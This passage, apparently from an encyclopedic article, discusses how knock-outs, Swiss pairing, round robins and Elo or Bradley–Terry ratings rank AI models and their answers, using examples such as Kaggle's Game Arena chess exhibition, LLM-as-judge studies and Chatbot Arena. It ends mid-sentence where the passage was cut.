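Many of the reasons for using a knock-out in sport come from the players and the audience. Rugby teams should have at least four clear days between matches, and a tournament has to fit into a calendar. Broadcasters want suspense, and a round robin has many matches that can no longer affect who wins. Models don't need rest, and the organisers can run many copies of one at once. A match that can't affect who wins is as informative about the two models as any other, even if it is dull to watch.

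Eight models need seven matches in a knock-out, 14 or 15 in double elimination and 28 in a round robin, and the difference in cost grows when games are long and the models are expensive to run. If people judge the answers, their time is the main limit, and faster computers don't reduce it. Waiting can also matter, because a round robin can run all its matches at the same time, while a Swiss tournament or a reseeded knock-out has to finish one round before it can pair the next.

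Averaging over draws is possible for software too, but it often wastes matches. Playing all three possible brackets for four models takes nine matches, while a round robin covers every pairing in six.

If a company withdraws a model during a knock-out, the model's next opponent advances without playing, which changes that opponent's path and possibly the champion. In a round robin, the organisers can drop the withdrawn model's results and still compare the others on equal terms. Withdrawal is harder to deal with when a new model arrives later, because the two can no longer play each other.

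## Knock-outs that have been run among AI models and their answers

The chess knock-out that opened Kaggle's Game Arena in August 2025 had eight models, a fixed bracket and seeds taken from earlier tests, as in the examples above. Kaggle also published a ranking based on many more games, which can be used to check whether the bracket put any model in the wrong place.

### The chess exhibition

*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists the entrants: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 4 Opus from Anthropic, Grok 4 from xAI, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek R1. All are general-purpose language models and are far weaker at chess than specialised engines. According to tontuftechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), each model received the position and the moves so far as text, without a list of legal moves. A model that failed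 to find a legal move in four attempts lost the game.

Kaggle ranked the models by its own preliminary tests and used standard seeding to place them in the bracket, according to Wind (2025) in the event's Chess.com discussion thread, *2025 Kaggle Game Arena Chess Exhibition Tournament*.

Accounts of the match rules differ. Wind describes best-of-four matches in which the first model to reach two points advances, and a 2–2 tie leads to an extra game that White has to win. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* puts the target at 2.5 points. The higher target makes more sense, because if two points were enough, a match could reach 2–2 only through a draw in the fourth game. Several matches finished 4–0, so neither target ended a match early. The models evidently played all four games, and a fifth if the score was level.

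| Round | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | o3 v Kimi K2 | 4–0 |
| Quarter-final | o4-mini v DeepSeek R1 | 4–0 |
| Quarter-final | Grok 4 v Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4–0 |
| Quarter-final | Gemini 2.5 Pro v Claude 4 Opus | 4–0 |
| Semi-final | o3 v o4-mini | 4–0 |
| Semi-final | Grok 4 v Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–2 |
| Third place | Gemini 2.5 Pro v o4-mini | 3.5–0.5 |
| Final | o3 v Grok 4 | 4–0 |

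The quarter-final scores come from PedroPinhata's *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (2025), and the semi-final scores come from Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena*. *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final* gives the result of the third-place match, and Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* gives the score of the final.

The play was poor. Kimi K2 lost all four of its games within eight moves because it couldn't find a legal move. *LLM chess* (McShane, 2025) includes a game from the final in which o3 gave away its queen on move 12, Grok 4 lost its queen a few moves later, and o3 went on to win. Even so, only one of the eight matches was close.

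### The leaderboard behind the exhibition

Google's announcement of the event, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, called the knock-out a "fun exhibition" and said the final ranking would come from an all-play-all, with over a hundred matches between every pair of models. It also described the exhibition matches as a sample from those matches, and Wind adds that Kaggle picked them at random. So the bracket and the leaderboard are not independent tests of the models, because the bracket's games were a small part of the same set of matches.

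The leaderboard Kaggle published shortly afterwards seems to have used fewer games than Google had announced. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) quotes the organisers as saying "40+ matches per pairing", and tontuftechies gives 40 games per pair, with each model playing White in half of them. If two models are evenly matched, 40 games between them give a 95% interval of about 15 percentage points either way, or 110 Elo points. A hundred games would narrow this to about 70 Elo points. The fitted ratings are more precise because they also use each model's games against the other models.

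Kaggle also estimated what rating each model would have among human players, by testing the models against versions of the chess engine Stockfish with known ratings. Here are the eight entrants in leaderboard order:

| Model | Place in knock-out | Order on leaderboard | Estimated human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 1 | 1686 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 2 | 1395 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 1343 |
| o4-mini | 4 | 4 | 1109 |
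| Claude 4 Opus | 5–8 | 5 | 667 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5–8 | 6 | 664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5–8 | 7 or 8 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 5–8 | 7 or 8 | – |

The top two ratings come from Chessdom and the rest from tontuftechies. The lower half of the table is less certain because tontuftechies is a blog, and its rating of 2,500 for o3 contradicts Chessdom's figure. Its rating for Grok 4 is within two points of Chessdom's. The leaderboard also included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were not in the exhibition and ranked between o4-mini and Claude 4 Opus.

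The knock-out ranked 22 of the 28 pairs among the eight models in the same order as the leaderboard, with no reversals. It left the other six pairs, those among the four quarter-final losers, tied.

The seeding helps to explain the agreement, because Kaggle's preliminary tests had put the models in almost the same order as the later leaderboard. If Kimi K2 was eighth, Kaggle's bracket differed from a correctly seeded standard bracket only by swapping the fifth and sixth models, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek R1, which were three rating points apart.

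Less accurate seeds could easily have changed second place. A rough calculation can illustrate this by treating the estimated human ratings as ordinary Elo ratings, ignoring draws, and assuming the same four models reach the semi-finals. Under these assumptions, four games with a decider at 2–2 give the same chances as a best-of-five match. Grok 4 would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64% of matches and o3 in only 3%. If the preliminary tests had placed Grok 4 fourth instead of second, standard seeding would have put it in o3's half, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have met o4-mini in the other semi-final.

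| | Kaggle's bracket | Grok 4 in o3's half |
|---|---|---|
| o3 wins the title | 97% | 96% |
| Grok 4 reaches the final | 64% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro finishes above Grok 4 | 36% | 94% |

The bracket hardly affects which model wins here, but it almost completely determines the order of the next two. Lewis Carroll made the same complaint about second prizes. Even in the bracket that Kaggle used, Gemini 2.5 Pro would finish above Grok 4 about one time in three by luck alone, and in the actual tournament a single tie-break game separated them. The two are so close in rating that their order on the leaderboard may not be reliable either.

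### Poker, football and card games

Game Arena held a second knock-out, in poker, on 2–4 February 2026. The top eight models on the poker leaderboard played heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, with the semi-finals on the second day and the final on the third (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Kaggle scheduled the release of the full leaderboard for the end of the event, so this knock-out, like the first, was an exhibition added to a larger ranking.

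Skill at poker is harder to judge by knock-out than skill at chess because the cards add luck to every match. Taking the entrants from the top of a leaderboard also makes matches closer, since it removes the weak models. If the best of eight models won 55% of its matches against each of the others, it would win the title only 17% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the winner were picked at random.

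Other organisers have used a bracket to decide a championship. The Stratix Cup, a football competition among models, had a group stage followed by a knock-out. According to LayerLens' *Stratix Cup Season 1 Semifinals and Final*, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 won it without losing a match, beating Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.7 Code and GPT-5.5 in the knock-out rounds. GPT-5.5 had won its semi-final 8–0 against Grok 4.3 and lost the final to a goal in the 90th minute. The unbeaten run is decent evidence that Opus 4.8 is strong, but one goal is very little evidence about how the two finalists compare. The semi-final scores don't help much, because the finalists had different opponents.

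Results from mage-bench, in which models play the card game Magic: The Gathering, look more like a reversal. Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 in the final of the first season. *LLM Benchmark Results*, by GregorStocks, gives Elo ratings for the second season after 214 games among 36 models. Claude Opus 4.6 is first with 1747 points, and Gemini 3 Pro is fourth with 1722. But a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of games, and so few games can't reliably separate the two models. Gemini could also have won the earlier final by luck, so these results don't show that a bracket favoured the weaker model.

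### Ranking answers instead of models

A chess model can play well in one game and badly in the next. A written answer is a fixed text, so when answers to one question compete, only the judging can vary between matches. If the judge always prefers the better answer, the best answer wins the knock-out whatever the draw. An upset can happen only if the judge makes a mistake, is inconsistent, or prefers answers in a loop (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Even with a perfect judge, the lower places can be in the wrong order, as in Carroll's lawn tennis tournament.

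*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes a knock-out among rival answers with a language model as judge. The method is meant to score all the answers accurately as well as find the best one, so the lower places matter. A judge that grades each answer separately has nothing to compare it with. In the knock-out, the judge scores the surviving answers again in every round, next to stronger and stronger rivals. In tests with three judge models on university exam answers and machine translations, the method raised the correlation with experts' scores by 0.07 on average.

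That gain is modest, and the bracket distributes it unevenly. The first round eliminates half of the answers after the judge has compared each with only one other. A worse answer with an easy opponent therefore gets at least one more comparison than a good answer that meets the best one in that round.

*ArenaRL* (2026) uses tournaments in training. Open-ended tasks such as planning a trip have no correct answer to check against, so the model makes several attempts at each task, a judge compares them in pairs, and the training rewards each attempt according to its rank in the group. A round robin among eight attempts takes 28 comparisons, so running one for each of thousands of tasks requires a lot of computation.

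The version that needs fewer comparisons is a seeded knock-out. The attempts have no ranking beforehand, so the method has to make one. It produces one attempt by greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next piece of text. The judge compares each of the other seven attempts with this one, and the results determine the seeds. The knock-out itself takes seven more comparisons, for a total of 14, half as many as the round robin.

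With eight attempts per task, the seeded knock-out led to an average win rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.9% for the round robin. The Swiss system and double elimination did worse than the seeded knock-out, at a similar cost.

Seeding is the most likely reason for the difference. All seven seeding comparisons use the same opponent, so their results are directly comparable, and they make the two best attempts less likely to meet early. A three-round Swiss tournament compares attempts with different opponents. If there are no draws and each round pairs attempts with equal scores, it leaves one attempt with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none. Double elimination uses its extra comparisons for second chances, which help a good attempt that has lost early but don't prevent the two best attempts from meeting early.

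This seems to conflict with the simulations by Sziklai and colleagues, in which seeding helped little and a Swiss system ranked the field better than a knock-out with the same number of matches. But they simulated 32 entrants, took the seeds as given, and measured the accuracy of the final order. *ArenaRL* measures how good the model is after training, which may depend more on identifying the best attempts than on ordering the middle ones.

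An unfair draw also does less harm in training, because each task has new attempts and a new bracket, so the bad luck doesn't carry over. A consistent mistake by the judge is more serious. If the judge rates longer answers too highly, for example, it will do so in both the seeding and the knock-out, and the model will learn to write longer answers.

### A new bracket for every prompt

Arena-Lite, which Son and colleagues first called Varco Arena, uses knock-outs among answers to rank the models that wrote them. Every model answers the same prompts. For each prompt, the method draws a new random bracket, and a judge decides the matches until one answer is left. Arena-Lite then pools the match results from all prompts and fits a rating for each model.

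A common alternative is to compare every model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. For eight models and 500 prompts, this takes 4,000 comparisons, compared with 3,500 for a knock-out on each prompt and 14,000 for a round robin on each prompt. Son and colleagues found that their knock-outs ranked models more reliably than the baseline method and with fewer comparisons, in simulations and with a real judge model.

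Drawing a new bracket for every prompt is essential. In the earlier example with models A, B, C and D, of strengths 8, 4, 3 and 1, the bracket ((A,B),(C,D)) made C more likely than B to win the title. Suppose an evaluation uses 1,000 prompts, counts how many knock-outs each model wins, and treats every match as an independent game with those strengths.

| Bracket | B's expected wins | C's expected wins | Chance that C finishes ahead of B |
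|---|---|---|---|
| ((A,B),(C,D)) on every prompt | 210 | 244 | about 95% |
| New random draw on each prompt | 249 | 173 | below 0.1% |

If every prompt uses the same bad bracket, adding prompts makes the wrong order more certain. Drawing a new bracket for each prompt avoids this, because the advantage of a better place in the bracket cancels out. Over a thousand prompts, the results come close to the average over all possible brackets, which the theorem on random draws guarantees to be in the right order.

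Arena-Lite uses fitted ratings, which also take account of each model's opponents, instead of relying on title counts. B would therefore lose less by drawing A in the first round.

However, the theorem assumes that match results are independent, and results on the same prompt are not. An answer that has won its first match is probably better than that model's usual answer, and it will still be better in the next round. Suppose three specialist models and one generalist answer a set of prompts, and the judge never makes a mistake. On every prompt, one specialist gives the best answer, the generalist gives the second-best, and the other two specialists give worse ones. Each specialist is best on a third of the prompts, and any two specialists beat each other equally often.

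The generalist beats each specialist on two-thirds of the prompts, so it is the strongest of the four by strong stochastic transitivity. But it never wins a knock-out, whatever the draw, because one of the specialists always gives a better answer.

Fitting ratings to the matches does not solve the problem here. The generalist meets the best answer in the first round a third of the time and loses. Otherwise it wins its first match and then loses the final. On average it therefore has two-thirds of a win and one loss per prompt, so it wins

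$$\frac{2/3}{2/3 + 1} = 40\%$$

of its matches. A Bradley–Terry fit would put it 70 Elo points below the specialists. A round robin on each prompt would put it 120 points above them. The knock-out goes wrong because it keeps removing the weak answers that the generalist would have beaten.

This example is extreme, because real judges make mistakes and a model that is better overall usually gives the best answer more often. But some of the effect probably remains in practice, because a weaker model reaches the later rounds mainly on prompts where its answer is unusually good. That would make the gaps between models look smaller than they are. A few full round robins on a sample of the prompts would show how large the effect is.

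### Swiss pairing for research agents

*DR-Arena* (2026) also ranks models by judging their answers, but it uses Swiss pairing instead of a knock-out. It compares six deep-research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. An automated examiner gives each pair of agents tasks based on current web pages and makes the tasks harder until one agent is clearly better.

The resulting order had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Search Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings by the differences d between each entrant's places in them:

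$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With six entrants and no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 12/210 = 0.943 only when the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbours, which makes the sum of squared rank differences 2. The two rankings therefore agreed except on the order of one neighbouring pair, and the correlation doesn't show which ranking had that pair right.

Swiss pairing saves few matches with only six agents. They make 15 pairs, and each Swiss round uses three of them, so five rounds without repeats would be a full round robin. Swiss pairing saves many more matches in a field like the 18 models of the TextCraft tournament.

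## How Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings correct for the opponent

Ratings take account of each model's opponents, so they can undo the effect of a bad place in a bracket if their assumptions hold.

### Elo: one game at a time

Elo's method keeps a current rating for every model and adjusts it after each game. When i plays j, the two ratings imply an expected score for i, which is its win probability:

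$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

The new rating is

$$R_i' = R_i + K\,(S_i - E_i),$$

where S<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. The constant K sets how far a single game can move a rating, and 32 is a common choice. With K = 32, a model gains 16 points for beating an equal opponent but only 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower, and it loses 29 if it is beaten by that weaker opponent.

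The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models start with equal ratings, play each other ten times and win five games each. The first model finishes about 50 points behind if it wins the first five and loses the last five, and about 50 points ahead if the order is reversed. This is useful for chess players, because their strength changes and recent games are better evidence of their current strength. A fixed version of an AI model doesn't improve between games, so the order of its results carries no information.

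Playing more games doesn't solve the problem, because each new game moves the ratings as much as the earlier ones did. In the long run, the gap between two models fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{400\,K}{\ln 10}},$$

or about 75 points for K = 32. Reducing K to 4 brings this down to about 26 points, but a new model's rating then takes much longer to reach the right level.

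### Bradley–Terry: all games at once

The alternative is to collect all the results first and look for the strengths that make them most probable. If i has beaten j w<sub>ij</sub> times, the probability of the results under the Bradley–Terry model, called the likelihood, is

$$L(\gamma) = \prod_{i<j}\left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}\right)^{w_{ij}}\left(\frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}\right)^{w_{ji}}.$$

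Only the win counts appear in this formula, so shuffling the games changes nothing. At the maximum, every model satisfies

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j},$$

where n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of games between i and j. The left side is the number of games i has won, and the right side is the number it should have won given its strength and its actual opponents. A model with few wins can therefore still get a high rating if it had a hard schedule.

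*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, before Bradley and Terry. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Elo update has the same form as the slope of the model's log-likelihood for one game. Elo therefore adjusts the ratings after each game to make that result more likely, and never revisits earlier games. A joint fit finds the ratings that maximize the likelihood of all the games together. With one AI model's rating fixed at zero, at most one set of ratings does this, so the same data always give the same ratings. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena used Elo at first and later changed to Bradley–Terry.

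### How unstable are the rankings in practice?

People who use Elo on a fixed set of votes often shuffle the votes many times and average the results. Daynauth and colleagues tested this on 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, with K = 25. Two runs of 10,000 shuffles each still put the same two models in different orders, and the researchers advise against using Elo to rank language models. Using a single pass in one arbitrary order is a much bigger problem than this swap. By the formula above, one pass leaves an error of about 66 points in the gap between two models, while averaging over 10,000 passes reduces it to less than a point, so the two models that swapped must have been practically level.

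Another test used triples in which one model won most of its comparisons with a second, and the second won most of its comparisons with a third. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking kept 77% of these triples in order and the Elo ranking kept 68%. On the smaller dataset, they kept 57% and 53%. A higher figure is not always better, because a majority based on a few votes may be luck, and a good ranking should sometimes reverse it based on comparisons with other models.

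On unseen Arena votes, the order of the two methods reversed, with Elo scoring 0.90 on their accuracy measure and Bradley–Terry 0.82. They attribute this to Bradley–Terry overrating strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. That is hard to reconcile with the equation above, because an ordinary fit makes each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total. The lower score may come from how they fitted Bradley–Terry or measured its accuracy. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference on votes from 2023. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Elo averaged over 1,000 shuffles scored 0.749 and the joint fit scored 0.750.

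The two methods ranked some models differently. Elo put Koala-13B ahead of Vicuna-7B, but the joint fit reversed their order. The two models were about even in their direct games and had beaten the same number of stronger models. Vicuna had lost fewer games, against both stronger and weaker opponents, while Koala had many wins over weak ones.

Disagreement among the voters is another source of instability. The method that gives *am-ELO* its name estimates a reliability θ<sub>k</sub> for every voter k along with the ratings:

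$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k (R_i-R_j)}}.$$

A voter with a high θ usually picks the higher-rated model, one with θ near zero picks at random, and one with a negative θ tends to pick the worse answer. When Liu and colleagues deliberately corrupted some voters' choices, for example by reversing them, this method cut the resulting ranking inconsistencies to 30% of their level under Elo or the plain joint fit. So fitting all the votes together removes the effect of order but doesn't protect against bad voters. The method also needs voters with a long record, and only 42 voters in their data had cast at least 50 votes. These voters accounted for 4,321 of the 33,000 votes.

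### The bad bracket, a thousand times

The four-model example shows how much the correction can do. Models A, B, C and D have strengths 8, 4, 3 and 1, and the bracket ((A,B),(C,D)) gives C a better chance of the title than B. If the organisers play this bracket 1,000 times, the expected results are:

| Model | Titles | Games | Wins | Win rate | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 1,667 | 1,178 | 71% | 8 |
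| B | 210 | 1,333 | 543 | 41% | 4 |
| C | 244 | 1,750 | 994 | 57% | 3 |
| D | 35 | 1,250 | 285 | 23% | 1 |

C has won more titles than B and has a much higher win rate, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above C and recovers the true strengths. Of B's 790 losses, 667 were to A, while 750 of C's 994 wins were against D.

The fit can't leave C ahead of B. If both had a strength of 3.5, B would be expected to win 494 games and C 1,055 against the opponents they played. B actually won 543 and C won 994, so the fit has to raise B and lower C until the expected wins match the actual ones, at strengths of 4 and 3.

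These are expected counts, and real results would vary around them. The true gap between B and C is 50 Elo points. After 1,000 brackets, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 14 points, so the fit would wrongly put C ahead less than once in a thousand attempts. After 100 brackets, the standard error is about 45 points, and the fit would put C ahead about 13% of the time. Elo with K = 32 would put C ahead about a quarter of the time, no matter how many brackets came before.

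### Pairings that depend on earlier results

It may seem suspicious that the fit works here, because the pairings are far from random. Whether B plays a second game depends on whether it won its first. But the probability of the whole record is a product with two factors for each game t:

$$\prod_t P(\text{pairing}_t \mid \text{earlier results}) \times P(\text{result}_t \mid \text{pairing}_t, \gamma).$$

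In a knock-out, the bracket and the results so far determine who plays next, so given those, the first factor is the same for every value of the strengths γ. Dropping it leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood and doesn't change which strengths make the record most probable.

Fang and colleagues note that statistical analyses often assume that pairings are chosen independently of strength. A knock-out violates that assumption because stronger entrants play more games, but their strength affects the pairings only through results already in the data. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, make the same argument for Chatbot Arena, where pairings also depend on earlier votes. The estimates can still be off when there are few games, but the error shrinks as more games are played.

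The argument requires, first, that the data include every result that influenced the pairings. It fails if the organisers use private test games to choose opponents and then leave those games out. Second, a model's chance of winning a game must depend only on the two models' strengths. The earlier example of a generalist and three specialists broke this condition, so no number of prompts would have corrected the ranking.

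### Why one knock-out is not enough

Suppose the organisers play the bracket only once. A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C in the final. The likelihood is

$$\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B}\cdot\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_D}\cdot\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_C}.$$

If model A wins every match, raising its Bradley–Terry strength γ<sub>A</sub> always makes the observed results more probable, so A has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. This happens whenever the ratings are fitted to a single-elimination knock-out alone, because the champion is undefeated.

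Fang and colleagues give the condition for a unique finite fit, which Ford proved in 1957. Such a fit exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the entrants into two groups, at least one entrant in each group has beaten an entrant in the other. Ten repeats of the four-model bracket fail this condition about 11% of the time, usually because D hasn't won a game or because neither C nor D has won a final. After 20 repeats, the failure rate is about 0.5%.

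The usual remedy is to add a penalty for extreme ratings or, equivalently, a prior belief that the models are not too far apart. A simple version gives every model one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. With the three results above, this gives ratings of about 180 for A, 15 for C, −68 for B and −116 for D. B ranks above D because it lost to a better opponent, but it still ranks below C because the only evidence about B is its loss to A. Correcting for the opponent requires repeated games and enough different opponents, which a single bracket does not provide.

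### When the schedule decides the ranking

The win probabilities so far have followed the Bradley–Terry formula, but those for the next three models, X, Y and Z, don't. Y beats X 60% of the time, X beats Z 90% of the time, and Y beats Z 60% of the time. Y wins more often than it loses against both X and Z, so there is no rock-paper-scissors loop, but X beats Z much more often than Y does.

A Bradley–Terry fit has to describe these three win rates with only two rating gaps, so it compromises, and pairings with more games have more influence on the compromise. With Y's rating set to zero, the fitted ratings are:

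| Schedule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of games for each pairing | 25 | 0 | −178 |
| Ten times as many X–Y games | −57 | 0 | −221 |

When every pair plays the same number of games, X comes first because it has the most wins, 130 for every 100 games per pairing compared with 120 for Y. Y moves ahead once X and Y play each other more than one and a half times as often as either plays Z, so it comes first when there are ten times as many X–Y games. Playing more games in the same proportions makes the ratings more precise but can't show which order is right.

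These results violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a stronger entrant to do at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Neither X nor Y can be the stronger one, because Y does worse than X against Z, and X loses to Y more often than it wins. Y is the better choice for someone who wants the model that beats each rival, and X for someone who wants the highest average win rate in this field. That average depends on which models are in the field, and Y would come first if Z were left out.

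Giving each game less weight when its pairing is common can make the ranking independent of the schedule. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, divide each vote's weight by the share of votes that compare the same two models, following a method proposed for Chatbot Arena. In the example, this puts X first on any schedule. The result is reproducible, but the method gets there by choosing average win rate as the goal. It also gives a lot of weight to pairings with few votes, which are the noisiest.

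As the number of models grows, a Bradley–Terry fit has to account for more win probabilities per rating. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, each with its own win probability, and the fit describes them all with 17 rating gaps. How much accuracy this loses depends on how far real comparisons among AI models depart from the condition that Bradley–Terry assumes.

### Loops in the judgments of language models

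Many leaderboards use a language model as the judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took four sets of three models and had two judges compare each set's answers to the same instructions in pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences formed a loop on 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a loop 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was barely better than chance.

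Much of the trouble comes from position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first or second. On more than 96% of instructions, switching the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences. Averaging GPT-4 Turbo's judgments over both orders reduced its loops by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. Some loops remained even where its preferences didn't depend on position. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more loops.

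Later judges have the same problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges on long answers to questions, reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Loops are most common when the options are nearly equal. Xu and colleagues also found this pattern with GPT-4 Turbo, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) traces it to older work on voting. The frequency of loops therefore depends partly on the answers, so it is a fair way to compare judges only if they judge the same ones.

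Counting loops misses cases like X, Y and Z, which have none. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested strong stochastic transitivity directly. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs from a set of 50 items, in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and whom a runaway car should hit. For every triple in which i ranks above j and j above k, they measured the shortfall

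$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\;0\big),$$

which is zero if the condition holds. They then compared the average shortfall with what random noise around a single ordering would produce. It was significantly larger in nearly all cases. When they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed, the violations remained significant for every model and task.

One proposed explanation is that a model's choices mix several orderings, each internally consistent. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, sometimes ranks Denver third-largest of the 50 cities and sometimes 41st. Nearly 14% of triples that include Denver violate the condition, compared with 6% of all triples in that task.

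The result is strong evidence that language models can break the condition when they act as judges, but it concerns judgments of jokes, cities and isotopes rather than models. A leaderboard ranks models by averaging over many prompts, and inconsistent judgments of single answers can cancel out in the average.

### Loops and other departures among the models themselves

They do seem to largely cancel out. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's judgments over all instructions and both orders, they found no loops in any of the 1,140 triples formed by 20 models. Smaller departures from Bradley–Terry remained. GPT-4 Turbo, also a competitor, was even with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but the actual figure was 72%.

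Such departures matter most when a leaderboard compares every model with one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Some of that movement must be noise among models of similar strength. A round robin with a Bradley–Terry fit agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena's human votes than the usual baseline method did, with a rank correlation of 0.964 compared with 0.950 after both methods adjusted for answer length.

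Human votes also contain few loops. Daynauth and colleagues counted 393 among the 57 models in their Arena data, or about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible triples. Their consistency test compares this number with the roughly 7,300 loops that random voting would produce. Passing the test shows that the votes are far from random, but some of the loops could still be real.

Votes pooled from groups that disagree may not fit any single ranking, even if each group has a consistent ranking of its own. Moondra and colleagues found large differences between languages in about 89,000 Arena votes. Grok 4, among the top five models overall, came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic languages. They also found that ratings are far more spread out within a language than overall, which they take as a sign that speakers of the same language agree. But some of their groups have little more than 50 votes for 52 models.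 In a group that small, many models will be undefeated or winless, and their fitted ratings will head towards plus or minus infinity, as they do after a single knock-out. Part of the extra spread therefore probably comes from the small samples.

The most thorough test of the Bradley–Terry model on AI comparisons is that of Bakshi and colleagues, who used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. For each pair, they compared the direct results with what the two models' results against shared opponents implied. For unrelated models the two agreed almost perfectly. For related models the direct results were more one-sided. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, when results against other models implied 60.3%. To describe this, they multiply the rating gap by a factor that depends on how the two models are related:

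| Relation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 |
| Same generation, different size | 1.26 |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 |

The effect also appeared in a smaller set of newer votes, with factors of 1.15 to 1.24 for related models. This is probably because similar models give similar answers, so voters decide based on the few details that differ, and the better model wins more reliably.

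This can break strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a new version is rated 80 points above its predecessor, and an unrelated model is rated 10 points below the predecessor. With a factor of 1.37, the new version beats its predecessor 65% of the time but beats the weaker model only 63% of the time. The higher-rated model is still the favourite in every pairing, unlike in the example of X, Y and Z, so the factors can't create loops. More flexible models that do allow loops predicted unseen votes hardly any better, which suggests that loops among AI models are rare or weak.

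Correcting for the factors left the leaderboard almost unchanged. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, for which Bradley–Terry already fitted well. The ratings are less reliable for predicting how often a new version will beat the old one, so Bakshi and colleagues recommend comparing the two directly. In their simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points, while estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off regardless of the number of votes.

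## How arenas choose who meets whom, and what that does to the ranking

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. It chooses a new pair of models for every comparison instead of following a bracket.

### Anonymous pairs and approximate ranks

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie, mark both as bad, or continue the conversation until one model looks better. The site reveals the names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024.

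Arenas lack most of the features that let a bracket favour a weaker model. A loss lowers a model's rating a little but doesn't eliminate it, and the same two models can meet hundreds of times on different prompts. Each model's opponents keep coming from the whole field rather than along a fixed path, so no model gets stuck in the favourite's part of the draw.

Arena also reports a confidence interval for each rating, while a bracket only names a winner. In the original system, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose entire interval lay above its own. Chiang and colleagues made the intervals wide enough to cover every model's true score at once. At the 95% level, the chance that even one model gets a worse rank than its true score deserves is at most 5%.

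This rule can still rank a weaker model above a stronger one, because it counts only the models that the votes have shown to be better, and a model with few votes has an uncertain rating. Suppose the leader's interval runs from 1300 to 1310. A model rated 1285 ± 5 is clearly below the leader and ranks second. A model rated 1280 ± 25 could still be level with the leader, so it ranks joint first. More votes for the less-tested model would probably remove the reversal.

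### The sampling rule, then and now

Chiang and colleagues chose each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about its win rate:

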